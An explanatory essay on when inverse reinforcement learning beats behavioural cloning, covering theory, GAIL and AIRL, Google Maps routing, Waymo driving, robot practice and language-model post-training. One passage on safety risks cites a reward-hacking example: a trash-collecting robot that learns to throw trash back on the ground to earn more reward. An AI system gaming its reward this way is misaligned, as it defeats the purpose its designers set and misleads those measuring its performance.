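# When inverse reinforcement learning is preferable to imitating human experts

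## Two ways to learn from an expert's demonstrations

Imitation learning is machine learning from records of an expert doing a task. Each record, called a *demonstration*, pairs the situations the expert met with the actions the expert took or, for a language model, prompts with answers. The system can copy the actions directly, which is *behavioural cloning*. Or it can infer from them a score that the expert seems to have been pursuing, then search for behaviour that scores highly, which is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). IRL usually takes more computation than copying and adds a step that can go wrong, so the practical question is when its results justify the extra computation and risk, and whether they do so more often as systems grow.

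### The vocabulary, on a taxi route

When a taxi driver takes a passenger across a city, the *state* is the current road segment together with the destination, and the *action* is the turn at the next junction. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network in current systems, that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in one run of the task, here the number of junctions before the passenger gets out. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. The *dynamics* determine which state follows from which action (turning left puts the car on the street to the left).

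A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour. For the taxi it might subtract a point for every second on the road and a few more for a hard left across traffic. Reinforcement learning searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected total. Written out step by step, the total that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the expected return is

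$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ the horizon, $r_t$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning ignores the reward altogether. It treats the demonstrations $D$ as labelled examples and picks the policy that gives the expert's actions the highest average log-probability:

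$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

If the driver turned right at a certain junction on nine trips out of ten, the best-fitting policy turns right there with probability 0.9. The procedure needs no map or simulator, and the learner never has to drive. *Imitation Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, illustrates the procedure's weakness with city driving. A learner that has memorised the turn at each junction has no basis for choosing one at junctions the expert never visited. A neural network will still output a turn there, but whether that turn is sensible depends on how the network generalises.

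*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained language model on expert answers, is the same procedure applied to text. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics consist of appending the token to the text. The log-probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is just the sum over its tokens,

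$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

so training a model to predict each next token of an expert's answer is training it to copy the expert's actions. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe pretraining in the same way, as cloning of the people who wrote the training text. Text does differ from driving in one useful respect. Its dynamics are known exactly, so a language model can produce as many trajectories of its own as the computing budget allows, without a road or a simulator.

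### Inferring the reward

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as reinforcement learning turned around. The learner has the states, the actions and a set of expert trajectories, but no reward, and must find the reward that best explains what the expert did. Most methods go through a loop:

1. Assume that the expert approximately maximises some unknown reward.
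2. Fit a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores above the learner's current behaviour.
3. Train a policy on that reward.
4. Compare the new policy with the expert and return to step 2, until no reward in the allowed family separates the two by much.

The result depends on the assumption in step 1, which may be false. For example, a driver may be lost, or may care about something that the learner's reward cannot express. *Misspecification* is any mismatch between the truth and the learner's assumptions about the expert or about which policies are possible.

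Why bother to infer a reward when a person could write one down? Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered with highway driving. A good driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, the choice of lane and more, and the two of them, competent drivers both, did not believe they could confidently state the weights. Their method therefore takes a list of features $\phi(s)$ of each state, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy. The policy's expected score is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. In each round the algorithm looks for the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin,

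$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ w\cdot(\mu_{E}-\mu_{j}),$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the expert's feature totals and $\mu_j$ those of the $j$-th policy. It trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the margin falls below a small number $\epsilon$, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. And because the score is linear in those totals, the mixture then performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert under every permitted choice of weights, the true one included.

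The algorithm can therefore stop without identifying the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it may never recover them. They tested it in a driving simulator on five styles, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible. One of the two researchers demonstrated each style for two minutes, and the learned policies reproduced all five. The experiment is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how well it works. The researchers picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds, and with no true reward to score against, they could only compare feature totals and watch the car.

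### The maximum-entropy form

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every route optimal. Whether the available behaviour determines the reward or leaves several that fit equally well is the question of *identifiability*. Real drivers also make mistakes, and then there may be no useful reward on which their behaviour is strictly best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with noisy experts by making the model of the expert probabilistic. Of all the distributions over routes that match the expert's average features, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing further. It has the form

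$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along trajectory $\tau$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A trajectory's probability is thus proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. A poor choice by the driver counts as improbable, never as impossible.

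Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood $L$ of the demonstrated routes, and the gradient is simple:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\bar f_{\text{expert}}-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[f(\tau)\big].$$

The gradient for each feature's weight is the expert's average for that feature minus the learner's average. Suppose the cabbies' trips contain six miles of motorway on average and the routes that the current weights favour contain four. The gradient for "motorway miles" is plus two, so its weight goes up. The learner works out its new preferred routes, compares again, and stops when the averages agree. If the reward is a neural network, the same loop applies, with the gradient of the network's total reward in place of the feature counts.

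The formula for $P$ is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. When outcomes depend partly on chance, Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant that counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, because the original formula is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. Their model used 22 features, such as road type, speed and kind of turn, to infer the drivers' preferences for roads and turns. On trips held back for testing, its most likely route shared 78.8 percent of the distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a prediction of the fastest route. The other learned models, which also inferred preferences, scored within a few percentage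 points of it. The study did not test behavioural cloning, so it shows that inferred preferences predict routes well, but not how well a model that imitated the drivers directly would have done.

### A classifier as the reward

Step 3 of the loop takes a lot of computation because every revision of the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether this is necessary when the aim is only to act like the expert. They proved that if the reward may be any function of state and action, with no penalty on complicated ones, then IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy that visits each state, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the expert does. A learner could therefore try to match those frequencies directly.

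Their method, GAIL, does this with a classifier $D$ that looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the learner. The learner receives $-\log D$ as its reward, which is higher the more expert-like the pair looks. Leaving out an optional entropy bonus, the two play the game

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big],$$

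with one small update to the classifier, then one to the policy, and so on. This is the IRL loop with the reward-fitting step done by a classifier and the full training run cut down to a single step. If the learner drives through alleys that cabbies avoid, alleys become a mark of the learner and lose reward; when it stops using them, the mark fades. Methods of this kind go by the name *adversarial imitation*, and *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) classes them as variants of IRL.

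### Matching the expert, or keeping the reward

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) rejects that classification, arguing that GAIL is not an IRL algorithm that seeks to recover rewards. Once the learner matches the expert, even the best classifier can't tell them apart, so it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The resulting reward is the same everywhere, which makes it useless for training anything else.

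IRL has two different uses, which the literature often conflates. One is to train a learner to match the expert's behaviour under the conditions of the demonstrations, in which case the user can discard the inferred reward afterwards. The other is to recover the reward for later use. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as the advantage of IRL over imitation, because the reward can be used to train a new policy when the dynamics change, without new demonstrations. If a bridge closes, for example, a cloned taxi policy still heads for it, while a planner with a model of what drivers try to avoid can work out a new route. The Stanford notes add that a learner that has inferred the expert's intent may outperform the expert, for instance by skipping detours a driver made by mistake.

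The second use has a much stricter requirement, because the reward must be right about routes that no expert drove. Success at matching the expert is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, for example, covers performance in the environment where the learner trained, and it holds even when the inferred weights are wrong. In a different city, wrong weights could produce bad driving. Conversely, an IRL method that only ties with cloning on the original task may still have produced a reward that is useful in other environments. Fu and colleagues found roughly this with their own method, AIRL, which did about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation and much better once the environment changed.

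### Rewards that do not come from demonstrations

A *reward model* is any learned reward function, whether or not it is learned from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs and pick the better one. The usual model takes the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to $y^-$ to be $\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and fits $r$ to the recorded choices. Sun and van der Schaar count this as IRL, but when the alternative is imitation, it is more helpful to reserve the term for rewards inferred from demonstrations, because comparisons alone don't include expert behavior to copy. Demonstrations show only what the expert did in situations the expert encountered, whereas people can compare any pair of outputs, good or terrible. Gleave and Toyer note that this can avoid some of the ambiguity but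 requires more mental work from the person answering.

A *verifier* is a program or exact check that determines whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite for code. Training on its results is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and involves no inference about anyone's aims. Most tasks have no such check, but a developer with expert answers can instead train a *judge* or *critic*, a language model that learns to tell expert answers from generated ones, and use its output as the reward. This is adversarial imitation for text, and so a form of IRL. It is appealing for tasks with a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one.

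### What "preferable" can mean

Whether IRL beats copying depends on the measure, and a single method can do well on one measure and badly on another. A roboticist with three recorded runs and a good simulator cares about performance per demonstration. IRL has a plausible advantage here, because a reward may be simpler than the policy that maximises it. A team with plenty of expert data and limited computing power cares more about computation, where cloning starts with a large advantage. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needs few demonstrations but took about as much interaction with the simulator as training the experts from the true reward, whereas cloning needs none. If conditions will change after training, transfer matters most, and a method that only matches the expert has little advantage over cloning, however few demonstrations it needs.

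The two methods also carry different safety risks. The Stanford notes describe a robot that earns a reward for each piece of trash it collects and may learn to throw trash back on the ground so it can pick it up again. A person wrote that reward, but a flawed reward inferred from demonstrations can lead to the same behaviour, and the risk grows as the learner optimises harder. A cloned policy has no reward to exploit, but it copies the expert's faults along with the expert's skill. It also provides no description of the expert's goal that people could inspect before letting the system act.

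## What developers do in practice, and why copying has been the default

Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation is the dominant way of training machine learning systems. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy human translators, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. Developers call this supervised learning and rarely think of it as imitation, but it has the same objective as behavioural cloning, with the picture or recording as the state and the person's answer as the action.

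Christiano allowed for exceptions, such as reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies a reward, and game-playing programs, which optimise an external objective such as winning. Outside very simple domains, though, designers still struggled to write rewards that produced the behaviour they wanted, so some turned to imitation.

The post argues from examples and doesn't count systems, and its examples are easy ones for copying. Someone who names the object in a photograph makes a single decision, and a system's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph it sees. A main worry about cloning, that the learner's own mistakes carry it into situations the expert never met, doesn't arise when the horizon is one. (Translation is a harder case, because the system writes each word after its own earlier words.)

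Language models have since applied copying to much longer sequences of decisions. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both forms of imitation, and Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation also shapes the RLHF stage that follows. The fine-tuned model produces the first answers that people compare, and the training objective usually penalises the new policy for moving far from the fine-tuned model. In robotics, the simplest way to obtain a policy is to imitate demonstrations, often recorded while a person operates the robot remotely, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* that developers also typically base end-to-end driving systems on imitation. In these systems, one trained model turns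 sensor data into a driving plan.

The popularity of copying is, by itself, only weak evidence in its favour. Developers may choose a method because it gives better results, but also because it takes fewer resources or because they already have the code for it. Their reasons are more informative, since each one concerns a practical obstacle that may be smaller in another setting.

### The costs that copying avoids

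Most IRL methods, unlike cloning, must run the learner repeatedly during training. On a physical robot this is slow and sometimes dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the problems with reinforcement learning on real machines: slow interaction, expensive resets, worn equipment, delayed rewards and safety risks. If a robot is learning to pour coffee, someone has to clean up and refill the cup after each failure. Driving developers can use a simulator instead, but *OPTED* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune driving policies, notes that reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, which multiplies the work of rendering what the car's sensors would have picked up at every step.

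The loop inside IRL makes this worse. Suppose the algorithm revises its reward $K$ times, and after each revision the learner needs $N$ practice runs to find a good policy. The bill for practice is then roughly

$$K\times N\times(\text{cost of one run}),$$

where cloning pays nothing. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, note that, with several exceptions, IRL algorithms require solving a reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step, so $K$ can be very large. $N$ can be large as well. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a task that offers two choices at each of $H$ steps. There are $2^H$ possible outcomes, which is about a million for 20 steps and a quadrillion for 50, and in the worst case the learner has to search through them to find the good ones. In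 Swamy's account, the need to repeat this search had confined IRL mostly to fairly short tasks with fast, accurate simulators. The worst case is avoidable, though. Swamy's own algorithms let the learner practise from states that appear in the demonstrations, which replaces the global search with a local one and can be exponentially faster.

For language models, the penalty is smaller than this reasoning suggests. Wulfmeier and colleagues timed training steps on T5, an older family of Google language models, with about 250 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared cloning with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, and with IQ-Learn, a form of IRL that doesn't use a separate classifier.

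| Time in milliseconds | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Generating a batch of answers | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

GAIL needs freshly generated answers, so generation and the update together take three to six times as much computation as cloning. Some of the difference comes from batch size, because the IRL batches included extra generated text. The increase is substantial but far from exponential, because GAIL avoids the full inner loop and a pretrained language model already writes plausible answers before the search begins. IQ-Learn can also run on the demonstrations alone, without generating text, and its updates then take 4 to 44 percent more computation than cloning. At these sizes, computation alone can't explain why developers prefer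 to copy.

Ease of training is probably a bigger reason why cloning is the default. Cloning minimises one loss on fixed data, and if the loss on held-out demonstrations starts to rise, the developer knows that the model has begun to memorise. In adversarial imitation, the policy and the classifier train against each other, so progress is harder to judge. A fall in the classifier's accuracy may mean that the policy has become more expert-like, or that the classifier has stopped learning. Wulfmeier and colleagues got GAIL to work on T5 only by starting from a cloned model and adding further terms to the loss, including the cloning loss. They still found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, a newer Google model family. The older maximum-entropy method, which has no classifier, can also be unstable. The Google Maps team saw large jumps in its loss when rewards came close to zero, and had to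 choose starting values, learning rates and stopping points with care.

An inferred reward is also hard to evaluate. A developer can compare a cloned policy's choices with an expert's on held-out examples, but no one has a record of the expert's true reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead checked whether answers with a high inferred reward also scored well on the usual measure for the task. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 no relation, was as high as 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but it was 0.17 for mathematics problems. They suggest that this figure is low because the usual measure checks only the final number and ignores the reasoning. That may be right, but someone who wants correct answers would still have little use for such a reward. This check also requires a trusted measure of success, and a developer who has one can often train on it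 directly.

Finally, the data and tools for copying already exist. The internet is full of text that people wrote for other reasons, and car fleets routinely record their drivers. Software that predicts the next token in a web page can predict the next token in an expert's answer without modification. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the dominance of next-token training to its simplicity and scalability. Those are advantages of the training process, and they don't show which method would produce the better model if a team had the time and skill to run either.

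### Google Maps, where the reward is what the developer needs

The clearest large deployment of IRL is in route recommendation. Travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety, scenery and road conditions, and they reveal these preferences only by where they drive. Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward for each road segment from trips people took with Google Maps navigation switched on, much as Ziebart and colleagues had done with Pittsburgh taxis. The Google Maps study used a road network with about 200 million states and a training set of 110 million routes.

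The main reason not to clone the drivers is that the destination changes with every request. A driver at a given junction turns left for the airport and right for the harbour, so a policy must specify an action for each pair of junction and destination. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a simple table of rewards has on the order of $SA$ entries, while a table for the policy has on the order of $S^2A$. A neural network would compress both, but the policy would still be more complicated to learn. A reward also takes far less computation to use. Google can compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results in a database, and use an ordinary shortest-path search to find the best route for each request. A cloned policy would have to run at every junction of every requested route.

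Training the final global model still took 1.4 GPU-years, and much of the study concerns ways to speed up the inner loop. The team split the world into regions that could train in parallel. Merging road segments where the driver has no choice to make, together with a second change to how the computer stores the map, made training 2.7 times as fast. The team also changed the model of the driver. For the first few steps away from the demonstrated route, the algorithm treats the driver as choosing among routes with some randomness, as in the maximum-entropy method. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the best remaining route, which is much quicker to calculate. Using ten random steps gave the best accuracy and made training 70 percent faster than with the full maximum-entropy method.

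The baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Its suggestions matched the driver's whole route 42.8 percent of the time. The inferred reward raised this to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team tested only in selected cities, the relative gain was 24.1 percent.

In nine test cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 percent of car routes. A weighted sum of road features, with weights inferred from the trips, matched 45.5 percent, and a neural network matched 46.3 percent. Adding a separate learned correction for each road segment raised the figure to 50.3 percent. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned from drivers' trips to route people through it. A good part of the gain therefore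 seems to come from learning local facts, which is useful in a navigation product but would not help in a city without data.

The study shows that inferred rewards can beat careful hand-tuning at very large scale, but it did not include a cloned policy, so we don't know how well one would have done. It also had conditions that few other tasks offer: an almost complete map with known dynamics, a fast exact planner, an enormous number of demonstrations, and a goal that changes with each use while the preferences stay much the same.

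### Driving: from human recordings to simulated practice

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, faces a different problem, because its cars must react to other people. In 2022 its researchers tested a remedy for the weaknesses of pure copying. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, with an objective that adds a reward to the cloning term:

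$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the copying counts. The researchers wrote the reward $R$ themselves, so this isn't IRL. One part of it is $\min(d-1,\,0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so the penalty begins when the gap falls below a metre. The other part similarly penalises the car for getting too close to the edge of the road. The car learns everything else about good driving, such as when to yield or how fast to take a bend, from the human recordings. This split is clever because writing a full reward for good driving is an unsolved problem, while a penalty for getting too close to things takes only a line or two.

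The experiment also included an adversarial imitation method, which makes it one of the few large driving studies to set copying, a form of IRL and a hand-written reward side by side. A run failed if the car collided or left the road. These are the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the scenarios:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered relative to the human |
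|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Hand-written reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus hand-written reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the hardest scenarios, where the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than adversarial imitation and less than half as many as cloning. Across all scenarios, however, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combination and covered more ground. The other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake for a car that behaved unexpectedly, so some of the resulting crashes might not have happened on a real street. This complicates the comparison, because 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined method were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for adversarial imitation.

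Waymo has recently described a production system that goes well beyond that experiment. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it reports that it trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The Critic also searches the records of real trips for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives and uses them as training data, so the system still learns from examples of good driving, though no longer only from human ones. The company used to rely heavily on manual driving data, but it has now recorded far more miles of fully autonomous driving.

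Simulation made this possible. Waymo (2026) has built a generative model that can start from a real event and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replayed recordings insufficient, for much the same reason that the 2022 experiment ran into trouble. The surrounding traffic in the newer simulator reacts to the car. The same article lists the Critic's criteria, including safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but Waymo doesn't explain where they came from. Engineers may have written them as rules, people may have rated examples, or the company may have inferred some of them from human driving. Waymo's practice is therefore good evidence that a leading developer found copying insufficient, but it doesn't help much in judging whether inferred rewards are the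 right supplement.

Academic and industrial research on driving has moved in a similar direction. *SimWAM* (2026) treats reinforcement learning with task-level rewards as a refinement of imitation and cites several recent systems that do the same. One of them, CarPlanner, uses rewards guided by expert behaviour, which brings it closer to IRL. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, builds on two training methods from language models, RLHF and RLVR, to improve a driving model's reasoning. Lian and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning applied after imitation can make the policy drift and that the copied policy limits how far it can improve, so they train the two side by side. All of these projects still use human demonstrations.

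### Robots that practise after copying

Robot developers have taken a similar route, with rewards that are often very simple. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, published one of the more detailed accounts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They first train it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The robot then attempts a task such as making espresso, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct it. The reward is

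$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

with $C_{\text{fail}}$ a large constant. In other words, finish the job, and finish it quickly. No one has to infer this from an expert.

A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Say it expects 400 more steps at one moment and, ten steps later, 350. The robot spent ten steps and got fifty closer to the end, so those movements did better than expected by forty. The developers label movements that beat a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and train the policy with

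$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid I,o,\ell)\big],$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the instruction, $I$ the positive or negative label and $\alpha$ a weight. Both terms are cloning losses. The robot learns to imitate good and bad movements alike, knowing which is which, and when it goes to work the developers simply ask for the good kind.

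Amin and colleagues chose this method partly because standard reinforcement learning updates are hard to apply to their type of model, which generates movements through a gradual process that gives no convenient formula for a movement's probability. The appeal of supervised training evidently influences how developers do reinforcement learning too. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso task and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

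Two 2026 papers scaled up the practice. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues from the robot maker AGIBOT and its research partners had 16 two-armed robots share their experience across eight tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A single policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent, usually after a few hours of practice on the real robots. The gains were largest on tasks lasting three to five minutes, such as brewing tea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* extends shared practice to as many as 96 robots, without asking experts for further demonstrations. It also describes earlier work that used predictions of the number of steps remaining as the reward. If a network learns to make those predictions from successful demonstrations, the reward comes from the demonstrations, and the boundary with IRL becomes hard to draw. Still, such a reward measures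 progress towards a task that people have already specified, and isn't an attempt to discover what the expert cared about.

Physical Intelligence went back to imitation for its next model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a general model with a single log-likelihood objective on good demonstrations, poor ones, failed attempts, and recordings of robots that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Labels give the speed of each attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. On tasks such as operating an espresso machine, the general model matched specialists that the company had trained by reinforcement learning. Because some of its training data came from robots of that kind, the result shows that once some robots have found better behaviour by practice, other models can acquire it by imitation, with its usual ease. It doesn't show that copying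 humans would have been enough. *Physical AI* sensibly advises adding reinforcement learning only when the existing policy falls short in a way that feedback from the environment can help to fix.

### Language models: other rewards got there first

Frontier language-model developers have also gone beyond copying. Swamy observes that supervised learning on an internet's worth of text did not make these systems perform as well or as reliably as people wanted. Developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for most of the strongest models. In much of mathematics and coding, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Alpamayo-R1* credits to DeepSeek's 2025 work. Pretraining is still imitation on a huge scale, and supervised fine-tuning on expert answers usually comes before reinforcement learning, although some training now omits those answers.

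Developers have made little use of rewards inferred from demonstrations. Swamy's account of current practice centres on preferences, and Wulfmeier and colleagues present IRL as an alternative for developers to consider, tested on models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Companies keep many training details secret, so some may use such rewards without saying so, but the public record contains far more examples of other kinds of reward.

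Developers have good reasons for that order of preference. They can test a reward model trained on people's comparisons against other comparisons held back from training. A verifier is even easier to trust, at least where passing the check is what the developer wants. Both avoid much of the difficulty of validating a reward that an algorithm has inferred from an expert's behaviour. The case for IRL is stronger where a developer has plenty of expert answers but no program to check new ones and no affordable way to collect comparisons, as may happen with specialist writing or professional advice.

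The move to reinforcement learning has also made IRL easier to try. A laboratory that already runs RLHF has software that generates answers in bulk, scores them and updates the policy. These steps were among the main things that once made IRL more demanding than copying. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that many imitation algorithms are simple to implement on such systems, and they credit Google's internal RLHF infrastructure with speeding up their own experiments. The remaining obstacles are mostly the work of learning the reward and the difficulty of knowing whether to trust it.

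## Theory: how the errors of a copied policy add up

Held-out demonstrations are a convenient test of a cloned policy, but they contain only situations that the expert reached, and a policy acting alone reaches others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) turned this into the classic argument against copying. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but a policy's actions influence which situations come next. If a cloned taxi policy takes one wrong turn, it may end up on a street that no driver in the data ever used. With no example to follow there, it is more likely to go wrong again, and each further mistake can take it further from its training data.

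### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the cloned policy's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters, which a test on held-out demonstrations estimates. To keep the argument short, assume the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

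Now imagine the expert and the learner setting out together, in identical traffic. They stay together for as long as the learner picks the expert's action. The chance that they part at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the learner's error rate at that step. After they part, the learner may be lost for good, and a lost learner pays at most 1 extra on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. Adding up the possible moments of parting gives

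$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner and $\pi_E$ the expert. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of any mistake is at most 10 percent, and a mistake adds at most 100 units of cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 10 units, a tenth of the maximum possible. It reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step. If the errors are spread evenly and the policy cannot recover from a mistake, the extra cost is about 4.9. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum possible cost for any policy, so it is no longer informative.

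### When the expert can correct the learner

The quadratic bound is based on the worst that can follow a mistake, but most wrong turns delay a taxi by a few minutes, however long the trip. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proves a bound that accounts for this.

Their argument lets the learner drive the first part of the trip and the expert the rest, then moves the handover one step later at a time. At the start the expert drives the whole way, and after $T$ moves the learner does. Each move replaces a single action. If the learner and the expert agree on that action, nothing changes. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most $u$, the *recovery cost*, meaning the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Summing over all the moves gives

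$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ u\,T\,\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's average error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If $u$ is 1 and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

However, a policy with $\varepsilon=0.001$ may have a much larger $\varepsilon'$. Cloning does nothing to keep $\varepsilon'$ low, because the demonstrations don't cover the situations the learner gets into. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and these corrections join the training data for the next round. After enough rounds (roughly in proportion to $uT$), at least one of the policies trained along the way satisfies the linear bound, up to an additive constant that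 doesn't grow with the horizon. The $\varepsilon'$ in that guarantee is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, so a network that can't fit both the expert's situations and the learner's will still do badly.

The method also depends on $u$ being small. On a cliff path, where one false step ends the journey, $u$ is about as large as $T$. With $u=100$, the bound is back at 10.

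### What IRL gains from practice

DAgger needs an expert willing to answer questions throughout training, and often there isn't one. IRL also trains the learner in situations it reaches itself, but uses the inferred reward instead of the expert's corrections. If the taxi policy strays into an unfamiliar side street, no demonstration shows the right action there. But a reward that favours the roads drivers prefer gives the side street a low score, and with a simulator the policy can practise until it finds a way back. This assumes that the reward scores the unfamiliar street sensibly.

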